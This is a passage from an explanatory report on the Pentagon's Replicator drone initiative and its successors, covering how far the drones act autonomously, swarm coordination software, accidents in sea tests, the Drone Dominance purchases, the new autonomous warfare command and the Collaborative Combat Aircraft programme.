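Replicator's founders have always rejected the number of drones as the only test of the initiative. Hicks and Sherman write that it "was never just about buying drones", and Kumar told The Wall Street Journal, according to WJBC, that DIU had wanted "to fill gaps and create a more competitive marketplace". On this view, Replicator was a demonstration that would force the Pentagon to deliver one thing quickly, reveal and remove the obstacles to doing so, and leave a method for meeting the next urgent need.

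The steering group's charter, dated the day of Hicks's announcement, describes each project as a way of finding and solving systemic barriers, so this goal predates the missed deadline. But Hicks set a quantity and a date only for the drones, which makes it much harder to say whether the reforms failed.

Some changes are concrete. Kumar said that small suppliers now have a way to get help with cybersecurity, and that officials have a way to decide what to classify while a system is still in development. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the spending law of July 2025 put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding the capabilities that Replicator 1 had begun to buy, though they doubt that anyone will confirm this. In November 2025 Hegseth announced the end of the Pentagon's formal requirements system, a slow process that Replicator had tried to speed up. It is hard to tell how much of this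 would have happened without Replicator, because the war in Ukraine was pushing armed forces everywhere towards cheap drones and faster buying.

Other evidence is less favourable. The Washington Times reported that Hegseth's initiatives appeared to have sidelined the steering group through which Hicks ran the programme. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) found that the department "continues to struggle to deliver technologies quickly and within budget". The assessment mainly covers large, expensive weapons, where a two-year drone project could hardly have changed much by then. But Replicator's founders hoped to influence the whole department, and there is little sign of that influence in those programmes so far.

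### Replicator 2

Replicator 2, the counter-drone phase, is the most direct test of the claim that the method could be repeated. Lloyd Austin, Hegseth's predecessor, launched it in September 2024 to protect important bases and concentrations of troops from small drones. This time Hicks consulted the services and regional commands at length beforehand. DIU had reportedly chosen finalists by July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

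In late August 2025 Hegseth created Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to lead the Pentagon's work against small drones, and told officials to move Replicator 2's resources into it. The Pentagon's leadership moved Replicator 1 to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) at about the same time. In January 2026 the task force announced its first Replicator 2 purchase, which was meant to counter drone threats within the United States. It apparently bought Fortem Technologies' DroneHunter F700, an interceptor drone.

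Replicator 1 made its first deliveries within nine months of its launch, while Replicator 2 took more than fifteen months to announce a purchase. The comparison is a little unfair, because Replicator 2 went through a change of administration and its schedule was to start only once it had funding. Even so, the method was designed to make the next project faster, and it did not do so the first time the Pentagon reused it.

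## How much the Replicator drones could do on their own

The best-documented Replicator drones could navigate on their own, but a person chose what they attacked. The software meant to coordinate thousands of them was less mature. Drone boats running it were still breaking down and hitting each other in tests weeks before the August 2025 deadline.

### What each system does without a person

The Pentagon's November 2024 announcement of the second tranche described the military role of each named drone but not what the drone could do without a person. The official release, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous Capabilities* (2024), also mentions long-range strike weapons and uncrewed maritime systems that remain classified. The most autonomous machines in the programme may therefore be among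 the classified ones.

Software navigates the Switchblade 600 and guides its final dive, but a soldier selects the target and authorises the strike. The soldier launches the drone from a tube, watches its camera feed on a tablet and marks a target on the screen. Software then holds the drone on that target as it dives, and the soldier can still call off the attack.

It is less clear how much the Altius-600 could do on its own. The Marine Corps wants it for strikes beyond the operator's line of sight, so whoever authorises an attack depends on what the drone's sensors send back. The release does not cover what the drone does if it loses contact after launch. It might return, circle until the link recovers, or go on to attack a target the operator had already chosen, with nobody able to stop it.

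The Ghost-X and the C-100 do reconnaissance for Army companies, including finding targets for other weapons. An autopilot keeps small drones like these steady and flies them along a planned route. Many autopilots rely on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises Reuters reporting that Ukrainian troops found Anduril's Ghost struggled against Russian jamming. The Ghost-X is a later model and may do better, but a drone that flies itself on a test range may still need much more help at the front.

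The Dive-LD, the undersea vehicle that is reportedly part of Replicator, has to navigate by itself more than the other Replicator drones do. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so nobody can steer it remotely for most of a mission. Anduril sells it mainly for surveying and surveillance, so this autonomy has little to do with weapons.

Most of the public evidence about the surface vessels concerns the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a small boat made by BlackSea Technologies. L3Harris and Anduril each supplied software to run it. A separate DIU request for interceptors shows most clearly what the Pentagon wanted from small drone boats. The War Zone quotes DIU as wanting boats that could cross hundreds of miles of contested water by themselves, wait in an assigned area and then chase down an evasive vessel as a group. Each boat also had to carry a small aerial drone to help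 it search, ExecutiveGov reports. These requirements cover navigation, search and task allocation but don't specify who would decide to fire.

The table sets out these functions. A dash means that the Pentagon's announcement and the test accounts discussed below do not settle the point.

| System | Navigation | Search and target selection | Decision to strike | Task allocation among drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
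| Switchblade 600 | Software, or the operator by hand | Operator, using the camera feed | Operator, who can also call it off | – |
| Altius-600 | Software | – | – | – |
| Ghost-X | Software | Finds targets for other weapons; division of work with the operator – | Does not strike in its Army role | – |
| C-100 | Software | Finds targets for other weapons; division of work with the operator – | Does not strike in its Army role | – |
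| Dive-LD | Software | – | – | – |
| Surface vessels (GARC) | Software, with failures in tests | – | Carried no live ammunition as of mid-2025 | Intended, but not ready by mid-2025 |

Admiral Paparo said in November 2024 that the right amount of autonomy depends on the mission. He would want a unit's defences "on full auto" if ballistic missiles were approaching, according to Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms*, but would conduct a complex attack "very circumspectly, because you're taking lives". The named Replicator drones are for attack and reconnaissance, so on this principle a person would authorise nearly all of their strikes. But Paparo was explaining how he would use such machines, which is weaker evidence than a technical limit would be. The Pentagon's approval rules for autonomous weapons are a further constraint.

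### Why thousands of drones need coordinating software

A soldier can operate one Switchblade without coordinating software. Managing many drones is harder, and the Congressional Research Service lists the staff needed to operate thousands of uncrewed systems among the issues for Congress.

If every drone needs its own operator, flying or sailing 3,000 drones at once requires 3,000 operators. If one operator can supervise 20 drones, it requires 150. Boats that stay at sea for days also need operators in shifts. With three shifts a day, the totals become 9,000 and 450.

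These savings come from handing routine work to software. Authorising strikes is different, because the number of decisions grows with the number of targets. If all 20 of an operator's drones find a target within the same five minutes, the operator has an average of 15 seconds for each decision. They can slow the attack down, or approve targets in batches and look less closely at each one. A force could require a person to authorise every strike and still have very little human judgement in each authorisation.

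The ratio of one to 20 is only an illustration. Anduril said that in an Army test called EDGE23, one soldier used its Lattice software to manage several aircraft that located, identified and destroyed an air-defence missile site. In a Pacific Fleet exercise, Navy operators used Lattice to connect more than a dozen uncrewed systems and data feeds. Defense One reports both examples from a company statement, which gives neither the number of aircraft in the Army test nor how often the soldier had to step in. The examples make it plausible that one person can supervise several drones, but they are much weaker evidence that one person can supervise hundreds.

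### ORIENT and Autonomous Collaborative Teaming

In July 2024, 11 months after Hicks launched Replicator, DIU asked companies for two kinds of software. One project, Opportunistic, Resilient & Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology (ORIENT), was to keep commanders and drones in contact despite jamming. The other, Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT), was to coordinate hundreds or thousands of machines.

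According to C4ISRNET (2024), 251 companies submitted proposals. On 20 November, DIU chose Aalyria, Higher Ground, IoT/AI and Viasat for ORIENT, and Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero for ACT. Breaking Defense's *DIU picks 7 companies to support Replicator autonomy, C2 efforts* notes that DIU did not publish the value of the contracts or a timetable for the work. All seven contracts were for prototypes, and only nine months remained before the deadline for fielding the drones.

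ORIENT grew out of the Pacific Fleet's need to stay connected to many uncrewed vehicles in contested waters. According to Defense Daily, DIU required that operators be able to redirect drones in real time, including drones beyond the line of sight. DIU also preferred a network that machines could join and leave automatically, and it wanted mesh networking, in which each machine passes on its neighbours' messages so that an operator can reach a distant drone through the ones in between. It ruled out proprietary interfaces, which can tie a buyer to one supplier.

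According to Executive Gov's *DIU Solicits Tech Proposals for Autonomous Collaborative Teaming*, DIU asked for ACT software that could prioritize missions, manage the drones' communications, and merge detections from different sensors into a single track for each target. Without merging, three drones that see one ship from different angles may report three ships, and the software may send a weapon to each. The interface had to let people plan missions and manage hundreds of vehicles.

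The winners described their work in similarly ambitious terms. L3Harris said it would supply a user interface, develop collaborative autonomy and integrate the whole system. Anduril described coordinating thousands of machines even without communications or satellite navigation, in an announcement reproduced in ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024).

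DIU wanted different kinds of drones to work together, which it called "heterogeneous collaboration". For example, a reconnaissance drone might find a target for an attack drone from another company. In a statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils winners of Replicator software contracts*, DIU argued that such mixed teams are more resilient than single drones or swarms of one type.

This was harder because DIU bought the software separately from the drones. Kumar said the software would have to work with "all manner of hardware systems", some of which might also need changes. Separate purchases let the Pentagon replace a poor program without replacing the drones, but someone has to make each program work with each type of drone. Six types of drone and three coordination programs make 18 possible pairings. Kumar had already named the short time for testing as a challenge.

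### How drones can divide targets among themselves

Task allocation and target recognition are separate technical problems. Three years before ACT, DEFTECH (2021), a North Carolina defence-technology office, posted a solicitation for "dynamic task allocation" and said it was not seeking computer vision. The software would receive the locations of objectives and threats, then work out which vehicle should go where.

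Robotics researchers have published many ways to divide tasks among drones. One is an auction in which each drone bids its estimate of what a task would require, such as flying time, and the lowest bidder takes the task. The drones can run the auction among themselves, without a central computer. The example below illustrates the technique, but it is not known whether any Replicator supplier uses it.

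Suppose an officer has approved attacks on three targets, and three drones can each attack one. The table gives the flying times in minutes.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Drone B | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Drone C | 8 | 7 | 9 |

The auction goes as follows:

1. Each drone bids for the target it can reach soonest. A bids 4 for target 1, B bids 5 for target 1, and C bids 7 for target 2.
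2. The drones broadcast their bids and compare them. A beats B to target 1, and C has no rival for target 2.
3. B looks for a target on which it can beat the best bid so far. It would need 9 minutes to reach target 2, against C's 7, so it bids 12 for target 3.
4. The drones broadcast again, find no conflict and set off.

The total flying time is 23 minutes. This plan works, but sending A to target 2, B to target 1 and C to target 3 would take only 20. The auction misses the better plan because A takes the target it can reach soonest, which leaves B with a long flight. Three drones and three targets allow only six plans, few enough to check by hand, but ten drones and ten targets allow more than 3.6 million. Efficient methods can find the best plan without trying every one, but they generally need all the flying times in one place or more messages between the drones, and jamming makes both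 harder.

Now suppose the link between A and B fails before they compare bids, but both can still communicate with C. If C relays A's bid to B, B gives up target 1 and moves to target 3 as before. The drones reach the same plan slightly later. This is the benefit of the mesh networking that DIU wanted from ORIENT.

If B loses contact with both other drones, it does not receive A's lower bid. A and B both fly to target 1, and no drone goes to target 3. If the link comes back in time, B can still leave target 1 to A and change course. Otherwise both drones attack target 1, and target 3 escapes.

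If C falls silent after the auction, A and B cannot tell whether the enemy has destroyed it or only jammed its radio. If one of them takes over target 2 at once, it may duplicate C's attack and abandon its own target for nothing. If both wait, target 2 may escape attack. A programmer or planner has to make the tactical judgements before the mission starts, deciding how long the drones should wait and which target matters most when there are too few drones.

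The auction assigns drones to targets but does not choose the targets, so how much people still decide would depend on who or what can add to the target list. In the example, the officer authorises three strikes and gives up little control by not knowing which drone will carry out each one. But if recognition software could add a fourth target during the flight, the auction could assign a drone to it within seconds, unless the system required a person to approve the addition.

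### What happened in tests at sea

The most detailed public accounts of tests are about the drone boats. In April 2025 the Navy office responsible for them announced a successful demonstration of the software controlling BlackSea's boats. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, quotes the office as calling this "a major step forward", but the next three months went worse.

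In May the Navy was launching 30 boats when some of them rejected their inputs and automatically stopped, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. The boats relied on Anduril's Lattice. The Daily Upside reports that more than a dozen stopped. Crews towed boats ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but its personnel wrote in a follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military. Anduril responded to the coverage with a blog post saying it does fail "a lot". It is unclear whether the exercise was a test under the ACT contract.

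Stopping is a reasonable default for a boat that cannot accept instructions, at least in an exercise, but in battle it would make the boat an easy target.

An accident in June shows how software can follow a sensible rule with dangerous results. Katrina Manson describes it in her book *Project Maven* (2026), in a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria. Support vessels were towing GARCs out to sea with their autonomy software switched off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released the safety lock on one that used L3Harris's software. Its autonomous mode required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat. The GARC sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, whose captain could not take control of it. It then headed back towards the boat while he was in the water. Another crew put their vessel in the way, and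 he escaped without serious injury.

Investigators blamed a mistake by the dock operator. L3Harris said that the operator was not its employee and that its software had proved able to control craft from different manufacturers. The boats then got a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of which mode they were in. These fixes are sensible, but the need for them suggests that the basic arrangements for handing control between people and software were still immature.

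The collision off California followed in July, and DIU then indefinitely paused its L3Harris contract. According to Dawn, a boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, BlackSea and Saronic. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that this collision and the towing accident both involved human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. Kumar had expected that connection to need work when DIU bought software and hardware separately.

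In these accidents, the boats failed at accepting commands, switching modes and keeping clear of each other. They would have to do all three reliably before an attack by a large group was worth attempting. None of the accidents involved a drone choosing the wrong target. Journalists uncovered only a handful of incidents, and a failure rate can't be calculated from them without a count of the tests that went well.

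In mid-2025, Manson writes, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel, and were even further from sending one to coordinate with other vehicles or carry out a specific attack plan. Allen was more positive that August, saying, according to MeriTalk, that the boats' software and data systems allow them to operate in swarms and adapt to changing missions. The two accounts are compatible if Allen was describing what the boats were built to do and Manson was describing what Replicator's creators would trust them to do.

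None of these accounts identifies a unit that received working ACT or ORIENT software. The Army brigade that praised its Replicator drones had Switchblades and reconnaissance drones, which soldiers can use one at a time. When DefenseScoop (2025) asked for updates on Replicator after the deadline, several Pentagon and military spokespeople gave none. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still wrote that swarming would probably require further advances in AI, communications or both. The same month, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered $100 million for prototypes of software that could turn a commander's intent into instructions for many kinds of machines.

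## The larger drone purchases that followed and how they are controlled

The Pentagon has ordered tens of thousands of small attack drones since Replicator's deadline passed. As far as public evidence shows, a soldier still chooses each drone's target. Software increasingly flies the last stretch to the target, but there is little sign yet that units have received drones that work as a group through these larger orders.

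The main purchase is the Drone Dominance Program, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened to industry in December 2025 with about $1 billion from that July's spending law. The Pentagon runs it as four contests, called Gauntlets, about six months apart. Soldiers fly the competing drones, officials publish a ranking, and the top companies receive orders at a price the Pentagon set in advance. *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025) put the original plan at about 340,000 drones over two years. Hegseth promised "tens of thousands" for the force in 2026 and "hundreds of thousands" by 2027. The program's stated goal is now more than 200,000 by 2027.

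Nearly all of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera and that explode on impact. The longest missions in the second contest were 20 kilometres, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. These drones could therefore help troops already on Taiwan but can't replace the longer-range systems Hicks wanted for the Pacific.

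### How the Gauntlets test drones

Gauntlet 1 took place in Georgia from mid-February to early March 2026. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, 26 companies entered, and soldiers had two hours of training before they tried to hit fixed targets. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* reports that the targets in the open were 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 kilometres away and that there was no jamming. Eleven companies won places on the leaderboard.

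The Pentagon made Gauntlet 2 harder. Its tender, S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), set one mission for strikes at 5 to 20 kilometres and another for fighting in and around buildings, both with jamming of radio links and satellite navigation. Companies first flew their own drones at a qualifying event. The best then had to deliver 120 drones at least two weeks before the main contest, and any company that missed the date lost its place and its payment. Soldiers trained for three or four days, then flew missions that the companies had not seen in full beforehand.

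Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that soldiers flew 1,858 sorties in Colorado with 23 types of drone from 19 companies. All 11 types in the long-distance mission reached 15 kilometres. Officials said that only 24 per cent of drones had reached 10 kilometres in Gauntlet 1.

The drones have probably improved, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The Gauntlet 1 figure seems to count individual drones, while the Gauntlet 2 figure counts types, and a type might qualify because one of its drones got there once. The qualifying event also set a minimum range of 10 kilometres, so the weakest designs never reached Colorado. The soldiers had days of practice instead of two hours. Selection and training could explain a good part of the improvement.

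### Orders, deliveries and acceptance

Drone Dominance publishes its orders and deliveries, which Replicator never did, so outsiders can check the official totals. In June 2026 Travis Metz, DIU's deputy director, said "We have ordered 30,000" in a release from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The same month, Breaking Defense found only 20,000 from ten companies listed on the programme's website.

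*Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that by 25 August the website showed orders for 22,320 drones. The increase is about what the third-placed company would have earned, since second place received an order for 2,400 drones and fourth place one for 2,240. The Pentagon had also given the fastest supplier, Neros, a bonus order for 2,000. Even if the website's figure excludes that order, the total is about 24,300, so "about 30,000" describes the planned purchases better than the orders placed.

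The makers had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones, or 60 per cent. The Pentagon had wanted all of them within four and a half months, and more than five had passed. Only three of the 11 companies had finished their deliveries. Some of the delivered drones were still awaiting inspection, including all 2,000 from Ukrainian Defense Drones and everything that Skycutter and ModalAI had sent, so the Pentagon had accepted at least 2,000 fewer drones than the makers had delivered.

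Roblin blames the delays on a shortage of parts. American law keeps Chinese components out of these drones, and there are too few motors, batteries, chips and sensors from elsewhere. Officials knew about this shortage when they designed the contest. They hoped large orders would persuade suppliers to expand, so some delays were foreseeable with this approach.

After Gauntlet 2, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more drones. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, reports orders for 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Under the tender, companies have two and a half months to deliver the first half of each order and five months to deliver all of it. If the orders date from late September, the first deadline falls in mid-December 2026.

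Hegseth's promise for 2026 is within reach because the Gauntlet 1 companies will pass 20,000 drones if they finish their existing orders. The larger goal of 200,000 is much harder. Even by the official count, the first two contests account for about 90,000 drones, which leaves more than 110,000 for the last two. Terrill expects the third contest in spring 2027 and the competition to end that autumn. If the final orders follow the Gauntlet 2 timetable, the last drones would arrive in early 2028. At the end of 2027, the Pentagon could truthfully say it had bought 200,000 drones while its units were still waiting for a large share of them.

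Some units already train with the new drones. An infantry battalion in Washington state used Neros's Archer in a live-fire exercise in May 2026, and Marines launched it near Okinawa that September. But the website tracks drones only until they are accepted, so it doesn't show how many trained units have.

### Who flies the drones and who picks the targets

The simplest FPV drones need a pilot until impact. More advanced ones have terminal guidance, in which software steers the final dive onto a target a soldier has marked, as on the Switchblade 600. Officials call the tracking "pixel lock". Terminal guidance is useful because a small drone often loses its radio link when it drops behind trees or nears a jammer.

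Automatic target recognition software searches the camera's picture for kinds of objects it has been trained to recognize, such as tanks, and marks likely matches. A drone with only pixel lock cannot choose a target, but one with target recognition could if its software allowed it to attack a match without human approval.

Skycutter's Shrike won Gauntlet 1 with a score of 99.3 out of 100. Its pilot controls it through a fibre-optic cable up to 20 kilometres long, which unwinds behind the drone. Nobody can jam the cable, and the pilot gets a clear picture all the way to the target. Inside Unmanned Systems suggests this impressed evaluators who had seldom used such drones. There was no jamming in that contest, so the picture probably mattered more than the resistance to jamming.

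Software could make more of a difference in Gauntlet 2. The tender lists features that officials thought would help, including automated aiming, control of several drones by one person, and the ability to continue a mission after losing the radio link, but states that these "are not mandatory requirements". Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* reports that officials at an industry conference before the contest described ordinary hand flying as the minimum and autonomy as something that could set a company apart. The Pentagon keeps its scoring formula secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much autonomy counted toward a company's score.

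Several winners advertise autonomy. Neros says its Archer AI can fly itself to an "operator-selected target", which is terminal guidance. Perennial promises "autonomous engagement" but also says operators flew its drones in the tests. "Autonomous engagement" could mean anything from pixel lock, where the drone tracks a target the operator has marked, to a drone that selects its own target, and companies have an incentive to choose the more impressive wording.

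Auterion, which came fifth in Gauntlet 1, has shown something closer to a swarm. In a live-fire test in January 2026, several of its drones shared information over a radio network and hit separate targets in quick succession after a lead drone gave them initial guidance. Auterion's chief executive said American forces might use the software by the end of the year. The company also entered the long-distance part of Gauntlet 2 but did not make the top five.

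The table shows how far the public evidence goes on each kind of control.

| Kind of control | Who picks the target | Example | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers to impact | Soldier | Skycutter's Shrike with fibre-optic cable | Up to 2,500 ordered after Gauntlet 1 |
| Software flies the final approach | Soldier | Neros's Archer AI | Up to 14,000 ordered after Gauntlet 2 |
| Several drones share out an attack | Unclear | Auterion's test | No confirmed order for this software |
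| Software chooses and attacks unaided | Software | None confirmed | None confirmed |

If all 14,000 of Neros's drones match the winning design, nearly a quarter of the drones from Gauntlet 2 will have terminal guidance. The real share is probably higher, since other makers sell similar features. A year earlier, the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) described soldiers searching drone video by eye for long periods and researchers still working on software to help them.

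The tender favors drones that continue their mission after losing contact, but it does not specify whether a soldier must already have marked a target. If the soldier has, the drone finishes an attack that a person chose. If the link fails earlier, while the drone is still on its way to search an area, it can abandon the mission or look for a target itself. A company could therefore meet the tender's preference with a simple autopilot or with a weapon that selects its own targets.

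Buying drones in large numbers also creates less need for coordinating software than one might expect, because the drones don't have to fly as a swarm. The tender requires one set of control equipment for every 20 drones. Each drone flies a single attack, so a soldier can use one set to fly all 20, one after another. An order of 60,000 drones comes with 3,000 control sets, and if each set controls one drone at a time, no more than 3,000 drones can be in the air at once.

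The pressure towards autonomy comes largely from a shortage of pilots. Two executives of Performance Drone Works, a drone maker, said in a joint interview in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials* that the government wants millions of drones and so also has to find enough people to fly them. A drone that flies itself most of the way needs a less skilled pilot, which is a practical reason to automate even if no commander wants to give up control over targets.

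### LUCAS and the war with Iran

The Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS) is a larger one-way attack drone with a much longer range. *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026) describes it as reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed-136. On 3 December 2025, U.S. Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, announced that it had sent a LUCAS squadron to the region. A Navy task force launched one of the drones from the deck of a warship in the Gulf on 16 December, according to Seapower Magazine's *CENTCOM Launches First-Ever Multinational Attack Drone Task Force* (2026). The United States confirmed the first combat use on 28 February 2026, during its strikes on Iran.

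A Pentagon release of 4 November, which appears in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), lists over 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 uncrewed boats and undersea vehicles sent to Central Command during the year. The other 24,000 or so systems, about 95 per cent of the headline figure, are defences against enemy drones. The release doesn't specify how many of the 1,300 are LUCAS, and it uses "delivered" and "fielded" interchangeably. Even so, 1,300 attack drones in ten months is more than the hundreds of drones of all kinds that Replicator had delivered by June 2025.

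In its basic form, the Shahed-136 uses satellite navigation and motion sensors to fly to coordinates that its crew enter before launch. It flies for hours without a pilot, but people choose its target. This suits targets that will stay in place until the drone arrives, such as a building or a radar site.

Ships are harder to hit than fixed sites because they move. *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) describes an emerging Army plan to launch long-range attack drones at targets that include enemy warships. A drone flying at 185 kilometres an hour would take two hours to cover 370 kilometres, and in that time a ship moving at 20 knots could travel 74 kilometres. Someone would have to send the drone new coordinates along the way, or the drone would have to find and recognise the ship itself. Jamming would make sending coordinates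 unreliable, so the case for automatic target recognition is stronger for moving ships than it was for any of the strikes on fixed sites.

### What DAWG did with Replicator

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over Replicator's first phase in 2025. In October 2026, Army Colonel Michael Penn, who commands a unit that began under the group, said DAWG had recently become Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*, reports that Penn's unit concentrates on FPV drones and small ground vehicles and leads work on Swarm Forge, a project to give front-line troops collaborative autonomy. DIU had hired three companies to develop collaborative autonomy for Replicator almost two years earlier, so progress has been slow.

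DAWG's most ambitious public project was a $100 million prize contest, run with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and the Navy, for software that DIU called an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. A commander would instruct the software by speaking, typing or using touch controls.

Suppose a naval officer says, "Keep their patrol boats out of this strait until dawn." The software might divide the strait into sectors, assign drone boats to each, keep some in reserve, and work out when each boat must leave to refuel. It would also have to decide whether the order allows the drone boats to open fire, and whether "this strait" includes the harbour at one end. An officer would expect a human subordinate to ask about a vague order, but software that settles these questions without asking makes some of the officer's decisions.

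All of this is tactical, because the officer has chosen the aim and the software works out how to achieve it in one place over one night. DIU wrote of a "battlefield commander's intent", which also suggests this level. But the same kind of interface could accept a broader order, such as to cut an enemy's supply lines within a week. The software would then make operational decisions about which routes to attack, in what order and with what forces. The level depends on who gives the orders and how much they leave open, so a programme could move up to the operational level without much change to the software's basic design.

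### The new purchasing office and the planned command

Around 1 July 2026, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single office for uncrewed weapons and the defences against them. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) calls it the direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned systems. The office took authority over drone purchasing away from the services. DAWG's successor now reports to the office, which also includes the counter-drone task force that took over Replicator 2.

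This is nearly the opposite of Hicks's approach, which left the buying to the services. A central office can overrule a service that would rather buy ships or fighters, but it still needs the services to supply trained people and units.

On 30 September Hegseth announced the U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters that would have a four-star general or admiral in charge and what Hegseth called "service-like authorities". Most American commands direct forces that the Army, Navy and other services have recruited, trained and equipped. Special Operations Command also buys some of its own equipment, and Hegseth seems to want something similar for drones. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a team called Project Agincourt will prepare the new command over the following year. Hegseth also ordered new career paths for troops who specialise in autonomous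 systems.

The new command needs legislation that Congress has not yet passed. In a memo of 30 November, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set 1 October 2027 as the date for initial capability. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they want to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. If Congress doesn't act, they write, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could probably assemble a working headquarters that way, but a later secretary could withdraw delegated powers much more easily than powers set in law.

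The command would be a headquarters that runs autonomous machines, though its name could be misread to mean that a machine runs the headquarters. Its approved mission is largely about supply. The command is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and keep adapting them. A human commander and staff could do all of that with telephones and spreadsheets, even if every drone under them waited for a soldier to mark its target.

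Thunderforge, DIU's planning project, is closer to a machine that runs a headquarters than anything Hegseth has announced for the new command. The orchestrator could combine that kind of planning with control of the drones. If the new command's staff used the orchestrator to direct thousands of machines across a theatre of war, it would help decide the order and priorities of a campaign.

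## Collaborative Combat Aircraft from plan to production

The CCA programme has so far kept roughly to schedule. The Air Force has flown two uncrewed jet designs and awarded production contracts for both. By early December 2026, however, only a few aircraft existed, and all those seen in public were test aircraft or had just arrived from the factory. The first big deadline, for at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, is still years away.

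The programme grew out of worries about the fighter fleet. In September 2021 General Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, said that extensive analysis showed the fleet "will not succeed" in plausible conflicts with China over Taiwan, according to CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The Air Force had been shrinking since the 1990s, partly because aircraft cost so much. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) explains that cheaper uncrewed jets could add sensors and missiles to the fleet and help it overwhelm Chinese air defences.

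### Promises and results

Kendall's figure of 1,000 aircraft, from March 2023, was a planning assumption with no deadline. In 2024 the Air Force hired five companies to design a CCA: Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. That April it chose Anduril and General Atomics to build and fly prototypes for Increment 1, the first round of development and production.

In March 2025 General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said of the two prototypes, "They're going to be ready to fly this summer", as DefenseScoop reported. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August. Anduril's YFQ-44A did not fly until October. (The Y marks a prototype, and production aircraft drop it.)

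Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the programme went from contract to first flight in under 18 months, which he called "almost unheard of" (Stassis, 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*). Counting from April 2024, General Atomics took 16 months and Anduril about 18. That is fast, but both companies had a head start. General Atomics based its design on an experimental jet, the XQ-67A, and in 2023 Anduril had bought Blue Force Technologies, which developed the original Fury.

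The Air Force awarded both companies production contracts on 17 June 2026. It said this was four months ahead of schedule, which implies a planned date of about mid-October.

| Date | Promise or plan | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Planners should assume 1,000 aircraft | Still the eventual aim |
| March 2023 | First useful aircraft by the end of the decade | Not yet due |
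| March 2025 | Both prototypes ready to fly that summer | First flights in August and October 2025 |
| Before June 2026 | Production contracts by about October 2026 | Awarded in June 2026 |
| June 2026 | One main supplier of mission software by summer 2027 | Not yet due |
| June 2026 | At least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade | Not yet due |
| September 2026 | At least 500 in service by 2032 | Not yet due |

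The early contracts are a good sign for the competition and the paperwork, but they didn't bring forward the date when squadrons will have usable aircraft. The Air Force still expects them by the end of the decade, as it did in 2023.

The planned numbers have changed more than the dates. The Air Force first envisioned 100 CCAs by 2029. In March 2026 General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said officials were reconsidering how many to build and how quickly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'*. In April the Air Force told Congress that it planned to buy more than 150 before fiscal year 2031, as Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* reports. That fiscal year begins in October 2030, so some of the increase comes from allowing more time.

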